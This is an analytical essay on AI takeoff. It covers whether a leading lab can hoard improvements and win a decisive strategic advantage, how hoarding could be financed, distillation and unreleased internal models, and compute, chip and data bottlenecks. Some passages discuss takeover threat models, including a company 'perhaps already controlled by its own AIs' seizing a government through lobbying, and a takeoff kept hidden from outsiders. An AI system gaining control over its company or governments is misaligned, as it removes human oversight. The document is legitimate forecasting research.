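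A leading project's methods can leak, and so can the knowledge that an approach works. Rivals who know this can look for that approach directly, while the leader has to search among ideas that mostly fail. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without fully explaining its training. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed similarly on tests of mathematics and programming, and published its training method. DeepSeek may have had other help, since US agencies accuse it of copying American models' outputs.

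Diminishing returns hold back the leader in particular. Suppose a small gain in ability costs $30 million to develop and raises revenue by 1 percent. In a market of $1 billion a year, the gain takes three years to pay for itself and may be obsolete by then. In a market of $10 billion a year, it takes less than four months. Until the market grows, lagging projects profit from catching up, but the leader gains little by going further.

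These forces matter less if the leader stops trying to maximise its wealth. A project that maximises wealth puts its AI to work wherever it earns most, which may be for customers, while one that maximises intelligence uses all of it for research. According to Hoffman, the two strategies become the same if intelligence remains the most profitable investment and the project can't borrow enough to do both, perhaps because it has outgrown the supply of capital. If returns to intelligence are also increasing, the leader could gain a lead that nobody can overcome.

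A far-sighted leader might start keeping its improvements while selling them still earns more. Suppose a year without sales costs $12 billion, and the leader thinks winning outright would be worth $10 trillion. Giving up the sales is worthwhile if it raises the chance of winning by more than 0.12 percentage points. With stakes like these, the decision depends almost entirely on whether the leader believes that one project can win. Hoffman points out that a single project with this belief can start an arms race, because the others have to defend themselves even if they think it is wrong.

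### Kokotajlo's case for hoarding

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could pull ahead of the others even in a takeoff that lasted years. He was answering the objection that a single project would have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project either publishes or hoards the ideas it discovers, and it can use its own hoard and everything that others publish.

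Suppose the world has published 1,000 ideas, the leader has kept another 100 secret, and each of ten rivals has kept 80 secret. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and each rival can use 1,080. The leader is ahead although it found only about 5 percent of all the ideas. If having more ideas helps a project find new ones, the leader's advantage in ideas grows.

Kokotajlo thought a lead of between four months and three years might be enough for a project to take over the world if it chose to. He reasoned that a 30-year lead would have been enough at times during the industrial era, and that AI might make progress 10 to 100 times as fast. One commenter doubted the historical claim, arguing that if the Germany of 1939 had found itself in 1910, it would have lost the trading partners it relied on and its tanks would have run out of fuel. An AI project years ahead of its suppliers would face a similar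 problem.

To stay ahead, a leading project would need funding that didn't depend on selling its best ideas. Kokotajlo noted that DeepMind had never made a profit and that its parent company was covering losses of roughly a billion dollars a year. He thought investors, a parent company or a government could support such a project for about five years.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano replied that the model leaves out trade. Projects routinely pay to use one another's private innovations. If the ten rivals in the example license their ideas to each other, each can use 1,800 ideas, more than the hoarder's 1,100.

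The hoarder could also buy licences, which would give it 1,900 ideas, but it would need money to pay for them. Christiano argued that a project that sells its innovations can spend the income on developing more, so one that refuses to sell falls further and further behind. Laboratories could go without sales in 2019 because they had little of value to sell. He expected that once their technology became really useful, those that traded would progress radically faster. He added that a leader productive enough to take over the world could do so just by selling products. Kokotajlo doubted this because he thought a government would tax or nationalise the company, or rivals would copy it, long before then.

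Another commenter suggested a compromise, which Kokotajlo welcomed. An AI company could sell a service while keeping its methods secret, just as Google earns money from its search engine without revealing the algorithms. It could also try to stop customers from using the service for AI research. The company would then give up much less revenue by hoarding its improvements, although distillation has since let others copy some of a model's abilities by training on its outputs.

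Kokotajlo and Christiano also disagreed about spying. Kokotajlo argued that theft wouldn't speed up as much as research, because spies would still have to work their way into organisations run by people. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. Christiano asked why the leader should be able to spy on everyone else if they couldn't spy on the leader. Kokotajlo answered that a secret is harder to keep across a large part of the world than inside one company, because more people can leak or sell it.

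In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he recalled security experts at major AI laboratories telling him that the Chinese Communist Party had probably already penetrated those laboratories. This weakens his case, although stolen code is less useful if the thieves need months to learn to use it. AI could shorten that delay too.

Kokotajlo also suggested that a project might pull ahead by having more computing power than any single rival. Christiano replied that if this were enough, combining several projects' computers would create enormous value, and investors would have every reason to pay for it. If nobody did so, that would be a huge market failure that needed explaining. Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether his view required such a failure. Competition law or distrust between governments might partly explain one.

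This dispute stemmed from a disagreement about what drives AI progress. Kokotajlo emphasised a few gifted researchers talking face to face, whom a patient backer can afford to employ for years. Christiano emphasised computing power, energy, data and other software, most of which a project has to buy. Laboratories now spend large sums on computing, which supports Christiano's view.

### How long outside money can replace sales

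Kokotajlo conceded that a booming economy would make it harder for a leading project to keep its improvements to itself. A backer who can afford to fund the project one year may be relatively poor the next, because everyone who invested in selling AI has become much richer. The two men therefore differed mainly over how long outside funding can replace sales revenue when economic growth is accelerating.

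A simple calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose a hoarder starts with enough cash to match a rival's current spending for N years, but the rival's spending grows at a rate g as its sales grow. If the hoarder keeps pace, its money lasts for ln(1 + gN)/g years. With N = 5:

| The rival's spending doubles every | Hoarder's money lasts | Doublings in that time |
|---|---|---|
| (no growth) | 5 years | 0 |
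| Year | 2.2 years | 2.2 |
| 3 months | 12 months | 3.9 |
| Month | 5.4 months | 5.4 |

Faster growth exhausts the hoarder's money sooner, as Christiano's argument implies, but the money also covers more of the takeoff. Suppose the hoarder needs to keep up for three doublings to win and has enough cash for five years at its current rate of spending. That cash is too little if spending doubles every year, but enough if it doubles every three months. The fastest takeoffs are therefore the easiest to finance without sales, provided the project can buy chips quickly enough. The hoarder could also invest its cash in companies that grow as fast as its rival, and the money would then last five years however fast the takeoff was.

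According to its accounts, Anthropic held $131 billion in 2026, enough to pay for more than seven years of computing and infrastructure at the rate it spent in the first half of that year. If those costs kept quadrupling every year, the money would last about 1.7 years, before counting salaries. If the company stopped selling, it would also give up revenue that was running at more than $30 billion a year.

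A government does not face this limit, because its tax revenue grows with the economy. It could tax the companies that sell AI and give the money to a project that sells nothing. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that acceleration would shorten the time this takes, but he was more doubtful about companies. A company with a hundred-thousandth of the world's resources has to double about 17 times to match the world, whereas a large country needs only a few doublings. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company, perhaps already controlled by its own AIs, taking over a government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it.

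### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo later found a different mistake in his argument, which he thought none of the comments had caught. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA means "decisive strategic advantage"), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

He compares two projects to identical cars accelerating up a ramp, one starting three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Published ideas are like a wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides most of the acceleration, the distance still grows a little, but the second car is soon much less than three seconds behind.

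Suppose a follower's stock of usable ideas doubles every year, and the leader starts with twice as many, which puts it a year ahead. If every idea is private, the leader stays a year ahead. Now suppose 90 percent of the follower's new ideas come from the public stock, and each project finds private ideas in proportion to the ideas it already has. By the time the follower's stock has grown tenfold, the number of extra ideas the leader has is up 26 percent, but its lead has shrunk from a year to about two months. If only 70 percent of the follower's new ideas are public, the lead shrinks to about three months.

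Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought a company that did 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff might gain a decisive advantage. If the leading laboratories stop publishing, the leader keeps more of its head start, because each laboratory has to find more of its ideas alone.

### Rivals that pool their methods

Hoffman suggests that projects with little hope of winning alone might share their algorithms and so progress faster than a project that stays outside. Suppose a leader with a capability level of 1 works alone and grows exponentially at a rate of 1. Three rivals at level 0.5 pool their methods, and each gains half as much from a partner's work as the partner does. Each rival then grows at a rate of 2, with half of that growth coming from the other two. They catch up with the leader after 0.69 units of time, when the leader's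 capability has doubled. Catching up takes longer if the rivals' discoveries overlap.

The coalition has to keep its methods from the leader. If the leader gains as much from each member's work as the members do from one another's, the ratio of its capability to each member's falls from 2 towards 1.5 but no lower, because the leader learns from three other projects and each member from only two. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would need tight secrecy and control by a few people. Christiano expected it to look much like the existing world economy, in which outsiders have to pay for what they use.

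A member could also take its partners' methods and stop sharing its own. If one of the three did this from the start without losing access, it would reach level 3.1 at time 1 instead of 3.7, because its partners would have less to teach it. But the partners would reach only 2.2, so a member that cares more about being ahead than about how capable its own AI is would have a reason to stop sharing. Hoffman proposes that the coalition enforce sharing and regulate other resources, such as computing power.

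Coalitions against a leader may not form. Kokotajlo observed that the second to tenth most powerful countries could together defeat the most powerful one but rarely unite against it. He expected two or three alliances of similar strength.

According to Lawfare, under Kokotajlo and his co-authors' recent policy plan "AI 2040", the United States and China would become highly transparent about AI research to avoid a race and delay superintelligence. Projects in Hoffman's coalition instead share to progress faster.

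### What the laboratories sell and withhold

AI laboratories in 2025 and 2026 fall between Hoffman's two cases. The leading American laboratories sell access to their models but keep most of their training methods and the weights of their best models secret. They publish much other research, including work on safety and measurements of how much AI speeds up their own staff. Open-weight models from Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot help keep a large share of progress public.

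The companies also restrict how customers may use their models. Anthropic's usage policy and terms of service prohibit large-scale illicit distillation, and OpenAI's terms in 2025 barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models. Distillation is also a legitimate technique, and Anthropic notes that laboratories routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models for customers.

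Enforcing the rules can inconvenience honest customers. On its newest models, Anthropic no longer lets software developers edit the earlier parts of a conversation around the model's recorded reasoning, because copiers use such edits to extract it. The company acknowledges that developers also had legitimate reasons to make these changes and has had to offer them other ways to do so. Even perfect control of its own service wouldn't prevent all copying. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that preventing rivals from buying other people's conversations with a model is much harder.

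At least one follower reportedly chose not to copy. According to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026), ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred the Chinese company's researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result.

The laboratories also have models that they don't rent out. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some of the results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. Rivals can study the proofs, but they can't use the models for their own research or train on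 the full range of the models' outputs.

The companies appear to be holding these models back for safety reasons rather than to outgrow everyone else. Mills's sources say the companies have struggled to make the models safe enough to release, and that employees are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use or stop training new ones. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Whatever the motive, a company that keeps a model internal can use it to speed up its own research without speeding up anyone else's.

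One option under discussion is to sell products made with the strongest models, for example in science or business, without giving customers the models. A company that did this would still earn income but give copiers far less to work with. This would be close to the arrangement the commenter suggested to Kokotajlo in 2019, and would remove much of the financial pressure that Christiano expected to force projects to share.

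### A takeoff inside one company

If internal models improve much faster than companies release them, outsiders may not notice a takeoff until late. Suppose a company releases a model every six months. If capability inside the company doubles in that time, each release is twice as capable as the last. If the doubling time falls to one month and the release schedule stays the same, the next release is 64 times as capable as the last, and outsiders see a sudden jump even though progress inside the company was smooth.

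People who think a leading project might keep its improvements to itself argue that AI workers would make secrecy easier. A company can monitor everything its AI agents write, erase their memories and prevent them from contacting anyone outside. It would need only a few trusted researchers to direct thousands of agents, so fewer people could leak its secrets. It would also have less need for the publicity that now helps it hire. Satellite photographs of its data centres would reveal little, because computers that serve customers look much like computers that run research.

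A company might hide its progress for fear that rivals would speed up, that foreign spies would try harder, or that its own government would stop the work or take it over. It could still earn money by selling the public access to weaker models and using stronger ones itself in a few lucrative businesses, such as financial trading.

A leading project might struggle to keep its improvements to itself. Investors usually want to see growing sales before they provide billions more, and the company may need feedback from customers to train its best models. If a government paid for the work instead, it would probably want to know a good deal about it, and foreign intelligence agencies might find out about it anyway.

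Employees could warn the public, but people have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI that they might not believe a warning without documents or a demonstration. Employees do talk, however, and more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills. Rivals can learn from such reports that much stronger models are possible, which may help them decide what to try, but they still have to work out how to train one.

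## Inputs that an AI project cannot make for itself

A company that keeps its best models to itself still has to buy chips, and can learn about much of the world only by interacting with it. This dependence slows a takeoff if the supply of some input grows more slowly than the project could use it and the project has no substitute. An input that meets both conditions is a *bottleneck*. A scarce input isn't necessarily a bottleneck, because a project short of chips might get by with better algorithms, just as Hoffman's AI could partly make up for expensive hardware with more software.

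### Three loops and the firms they run through

In 2025, the research organisation Forethought described three ways in which better AI could lead to still better AI. In the *software* loop, AI does the work of the technical staff at a company like OpenAI and finds better algorithms, training data and ways of using finished models. In the *chip technology* loop, AI takes over research at firms such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds the machines that print them). In the *chip production* loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories.

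The table gives Forethought's estimates, which it calls very rough. *Effective compute* means computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone speeds itself up | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
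| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold |

A self-improvement loop speeds up if doubling its input more than doubles its output. For software, Forethought's central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of cognitive work, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the simplest version of such a loop, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last at a value of 1.2. At 0.4, each takes almost three times as long as the last, so the growth rate falls toward zero.

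The figures for hardware are more favourable. Each doubling of chip research has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, although that research included equipment and physical experiments as well as thought. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots, so even a small improvement in the robots themselves would make growth accelerate.

Only the software loop can run inside one project, on chips it already owns. The other two loops depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and elsewhere. A project would have to buy from these companies, get them to use its AI, or replace them. The software loop is therefore the quickest, but it is also the least likely to keep accelerating.

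Forethought expects AI to automate software research before chip research, because software research is entirely virtual and AI laboratories can collect data on how their own staff do it. Chip researchers often learn their skills by apprenticeship outside those laboratories, and they need to run physical experiments.

The stage of a takeoff at which outside suppliers matter would depend on how strong the software loop is. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software rapidly raises effective compute by a factor of about a thousand and then slows, and further progress has to wait for hardware. In another, software raises effective compute by a factor of a million or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays at chip companies so much that progress never noticeably slows. If the software loop is too weak to accelerate, the takeoff begins at about the pace of progress in 2020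 to 2024 and speeds up as AI and robots expand the whole industry.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that loops other than the algorithmic one may take five to 20 years, rather than a few months, to have dramatic effects. These other loops can also strengthen the software loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research but automates only 5 percent of other research sectors. Growth still became explosive within six years, because discoveries in one sector helped the others and higher output paid for more research. Reliance on other industries need not prevent a takeoff, but six years is much longer than the days or months of the classic scenarios.

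### When thought can replace compute

How far software can improve on a fixed stock of chips depends on how much AI research needs those chips. Researchers have to train a model with a new method to find out whether it works, so research needs computing power to run experiments as well as labour to devise them. If AI provided a thousand times as much labour, the extra labour could lead to better experiments, or most of it could sit idle while experiments run.

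The *elasticity of substitution* (σ) measures how easily one input can replace another. When the relative price of two inputs changes by 1 percent, a buyer who minimizes costs changes the ratio between them by about σ percent. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute and σ is 2, a laboratory uses about 2 percent more compute per researcher. If σ is 0, the ratio stays the same because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute.

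Suppose that thinking labour L and compute K matter equally at the start, when both are 1. Economists often use this formula for the speed of research:

speed = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table shows what happens when labour increases and compute stays at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible speed |
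|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (either input can replace the other) | 5.5 | 500 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the top row, the AI researchers can work out by reasoning what they would otherwise learn from experiments. In the bottom row, they add nothing, because no chips are free to test their ideas. For any elasticity below 1, the available compute sets a maximum speed for research, however intelligent the researchers are.

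A maximum speed also prevents software from exploding under fairly ordinary assumptions. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use an equation of this form:

dA/dt = A^φ · F^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, F is the research speed from the formula above, φ measures how past discoveries affect the next ones, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. Better algorithms let the laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, so labour grows in proportion to A. With φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8, the outcome depends on σ. If σ is above 1, F eventually grows in proportion to A, so the exponents add up to 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 and A diverges. If σ is exactly 1, F grows only as the square root of A, so the total is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and A doesn't diverge. If σ is below 1, F levels off at its maximum and the total is only 0.4.

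If σ is below 1, an explosion requires φ above 1. But then a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### Two estimates from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the rental price of chips, in 27 yearly observations. Wages came from company accounts where possible, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and similar sources.

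As compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, laboratories bought much more of it per researcher. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between the two of 2.58, which suggests that research labor could easily replace compute. When they instead assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, and counted how many of these a laboratory could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity of substitution can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research needs labor and compute in fixed proportions.

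The same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages and a laboratory buys four times as much compute per researcher. The elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is then 2. But if the largest models also need eight times as much compute, an experiment at that scale costs four times as much, and the laboratory runs half as many per researcher. The elasticity between researchers and large experiments is then 0.5.

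Both estimates rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure for how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and they assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every firm in every year. The size of this ratio doesn't matter if it was constant, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially vulnerable because the assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than the assumed one to three.

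The higher estimate also depends on the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu call the results of all their checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, although its margin of error includes 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

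### How large the experiments have to be

The two estimates differ on whether small experiments are enough. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most have needed the most compute to find and validate. A commenter replied that the three largest advances in the study, including the transformer, were all first found at a tiny scale. Each took the equivalent of about an hour on one advanced chip, or roughly a ten-millionth of the compute used in a leading training run. An improvement can therefore help large models most and still show up in small ones. The harder problem may be predicting which of the many improvements that work in small models will also work in large ones.

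Davidson argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that the number of experiments on models close in size to the largest has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed, but it apparently did not. This is evidence against an elasticity near zero. It is weaker evidence against 0.7 or 0.8, because laboratories also hired many more researchers during those years.

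Estimates of the elasticity in other industries mostly lie between about 0.45 and 0.87. One study of American manufacturing found 0.7, which would limit AI research to five or six times its present speed. Davidson finds any limit below ten times implausible. Factory studies measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones, and factories, unlike AI researchers, can't run small experiments to predict how a full-scale system will perform. Davidson thinks the elasticity for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so that a shortage of compute would not stop the early stages of an explosion but might stop the later ones. By the formula, though, once labour has grown a thousandfold, research is already about three times as fast with an elasticity of 1 as with 0.83.

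A commenter on Davidson's post objected to applying the formula from today's starting point. In a world with all of today's chips but only one slow-thinking AI researcher, the same reasoning would imply that billions of geniuses could do only a few times as much as that one person. Real laboratories already do far more than a few times what that person could, so the formula means little unless one knows how scarce compute is now compared with labour.

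Tests of AI research could give more direct evidence. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments. The AI decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes and runs the code. Each run allows 40 hours on a single advanced chip, and the main challenge is to use that time well. If an AI matched an expert's score with half the chip time, its better judgement would have made up for the other half.

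Such tests can measure how far judgement replaces compute in small experiments, but not whether it can replace compute for the largest models. The gains from choosing experiments well are also limited, because even a perfect researcher has to run some experiments.

### Whether the software loop is strong enough

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the strength of the software loop from OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT. Each year, compute spending grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold, while AI training efficiency tripled. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, each doubling of total effort produced about 0.96 doublings of efficiency. If compute stays fixed and σ is 1, only the third that comes from labour can grow, so the figure falls to 0.32. Doubling cognitive labour would then raise efficiency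 by only about 25 percent, too little for the loop to accelerate.

Ho and Whitfill stress that their data leave out research from universities and other companies. Including it could raise the estimate, because academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's. But the higher figure would describe the whole field, so a project that cut itself off from outside research couldn't count on the same return from its own work.

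Cunningham and colleagues find that, with no further growth in chips or human staff, AI progress would accelerate only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than the model that Anthropic offered in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive by the spring of 2026. Even if their reports are accurate, that is a gain of only 9 percent per point, which is below the 15 percent threshold.

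Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was probably not yet self-sustaining, though the feedback appeared to be getting stronger. Their figure is an average over more than a year, so it could hide a recent rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Compute could also limit progress after an algorithm has been found, if the algorithm works well only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality A. With T = 10, raising A from 4 to 10 raises capability from 40 to 100, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more until the project gets more chips. Even perfect AI researchers who needed no experiments would then depend on chip suppliers.

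Other limits would remain even if chips were plentiful. Some discoveries depend on the results of earlier experiments, so a million AI researchers can't complete a long chain of them in five minutes. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* discusses this limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers research tasks that only people can do. If research needs every kind of task, the human tasks hold up the rest, and making AI more efficient helps less and less. AI therefore also has to become capable of more of those tasks. The paper's model assumes no shortage of compute for training or experiments.

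### Experience of the outside world

An AI sealed in a data centre could have plenty of chips and still lack information. Even if it had already read nearly everything people had published, it would get no new measurements, customers or mistakes to learn from. It could improve its own code, since a computer can check the results in minutes, but it could not find out whether a new drug worked or whether people liked a new product.

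Cunningham and colleagues say the likely result is faster progress in *narrow* capabilities, those useful for improving algorithms, without a matching speedup in the *broad* capabilities that matter to the economy. The software loop needs only the narrow ones. A sealed AI might therefore improve quickly at its own research but much more slowly at medicine or management.

Faster thinking also helps little when most of a project's time is spent waiting for results from the outside world. If an engineer spends one day designing a part and nine days waiting for a factory to make and test it, an AI that designs a hundred times as fast would speed up the whole process by only 11 percent.

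Even narrow progress may come in spurts. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only the one whose results are easy to check. If it makes that process a hundred times as efficient, the total compute needed falls from 100 units to 50.5. Overall efficiency almost doubles, but further gains then depend almost entirely on improving the other process.

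Genewein and colleagues think that AI models may overcome a shortage of good data relatively smoothly by making their own, training on what happens when they act in simulations and in the real world. This already works well in games, mathematics and programming, where a computer can generate problems and check answers. But a simulation of a chemical reaction or a market is only as accurate as the knowledge used to build it, and an AI trained in it could learn its errors. An AI in a sealed data centre also could not train in the real world.

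Robots could run physical experiments without human technicians. That would save labour and let many experiments run at once, but cells would take just as long to grow. The project would still need materials and instruments, so automated laboratories would reduce its dependence on people more than its dependence on suppliers.

A better reply is that narrow research might lead to methods that learn from far less experience. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI devoted to improving its test scores could discover such methods, including ones that let models keep learning while in use. The sealed AI would then become broadly competent soon after it gained access to the outside world. The need for real-world experience would still delay takeoff, but perhaps only by weeks, and the project could absorb that experience in one rapid burst, like the stocks of text and hardware in Bostrom's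 overhangs.

Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one writer who attributes most algorithmic progress to better data, and a study whose findings imply that data won't become a bottleneck. Some of the gains, such as those from filtering web text, are probably available only once. Others come from practice tasks that AI could help to write.

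### The shortages of 2026

Memory chips became scarce in 2026 because AI data centres need so many of them. AI companies can temporarily relieve their own shortage by outbidding the makers of phones and computers, even when the total supply is fixed. If AI companies already used half the supply, for example, buying the rest would only double the number of chips they get, and further growth would have to wait for new factories.

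Chips also need data centres to run in, and an AI company can't get a community's consent to build one by improving its software. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Chinese laboratories faced a harsher shortage. In July, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to meet demand (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). On 19 November, a US rule took effect that requires licences for Chinese companies to access large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. They had been able to use Nvidia's processors in such data centres without importing them.

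Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is only a company's forecast, so it is weak evidence of what the rule will do.

The forecast also doesn't show how easily Moonshot could replace compute with thought. If Moonshot needs the two in fixed proportions, it would have to lose half its compute for its speed to halve. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 and equal weights, it would have to lose three quarters. If either input could fully replace the other, it would have to lose all its compute. Distinguishing these cases would require knowing how much of Moonshot's computing power is overseas. Training the final model complicates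 the comparison, because the same training run takes about twice as long on half as many chips, regardless of how good the researchers are.

Chinese companies have tried to make up for tighter access to chips by using another outside input, the outputs of American models. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, found that this use was increasingly sophisticated and partly intended to offset the limits on chips. American laboratories were meanwhile strengthening their defences against such training, known as distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes developers losing access to both the chips and the models.

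Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed that date. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on the defences against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times as large. If so, Z.ai's own research made up for a good part of the compute it lacked.

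The effect on Moonshot's distance from the frontier could be large. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best public closed models when its weights came out. If every major release started that far behind and did not improve until the next one, the average lag would be about five months with releases every six months, and about eight months with yearly releases.

The frontier need not slow down, because others can still rent the chips that Chinese companies can't. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have approached American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the hourly price of one advanced Nvidia chip fell by 7 percent between the end of October and late November. In the short run, the rule may widen the American lead without slowing the takeoff as a whole, and cheaper chips could help American laboratories go faster. In the longer run, the rule could increase the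 world's supply of chips. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) say that the restrictions give China more reason to develop its own advanced chips faster.

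## How much of current AI progress comes from outside

Much of AI laboratories' progress comes from using more computing power, so a chip shortage hurts them. If the compute used to train leading models grows fourfold a year, while better algorithms and data triple what each unit of compute achieves, effective compute grows twelvefold. We can divide this growth into shares by comparing logarithms. The logarithm of 4 is 56 percent of the logarithm of 12, so compute supplies 56 percent of the growth and efficiency supplies 44 percent.

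A laboratory that buys all its chips gets the 56 percent of progress due to computing power from outside, but only part of that comes from chipmakers' inventions. If computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, as it has for decades, better chips account for 16 percentage points and a bigger budget for the other 40. The 44 percent from efficiency combines the work of the laboratory's own staff and AI with methods that others published and data from suppliers. If half of it came from outside, the total from outside would be 78 percent.

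### Estimates of the two growth rates

The growth rate of compute is fairly well established. By one estimate, training compute for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. Efficiency is much harder to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between about 2.8-fold and fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. If compute grows fourfold a year, it accounts for 38 percent of progress when efficiency grows tenfold, 67 percent when efficiency grows twofold and 26 percent when efficiency grows fiftyfold.

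The range is wide partly because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used. Compute and algorithms have also improved at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries to do so by comparing models trained with the same recipe to see how much compute alone helps. It then attributes the rest of each model's capability to better algorithms, although this remainder also includes the effect of better data.

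At Anthropic, at least, the share of progress due to compute has probably fallen recently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. If compute supplied 56 percent of the earlier growth and kept growing at the same rate, it would now supply 28 percent.

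### A few published ideas

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that adopting the transformer gave the same gain as using about seven times as much compute. By that estimate, the transformer accounted for roughly 20 percent of the total algorithmic gain over nine years, measured on a logarithmic scale, and many other improvements accounted for the rest.

Later experiments point to a few large innovations. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations from small models one at a time. Most made less than a twofold difference. Together, the innovations made a modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network. Multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so their effects overlapped.

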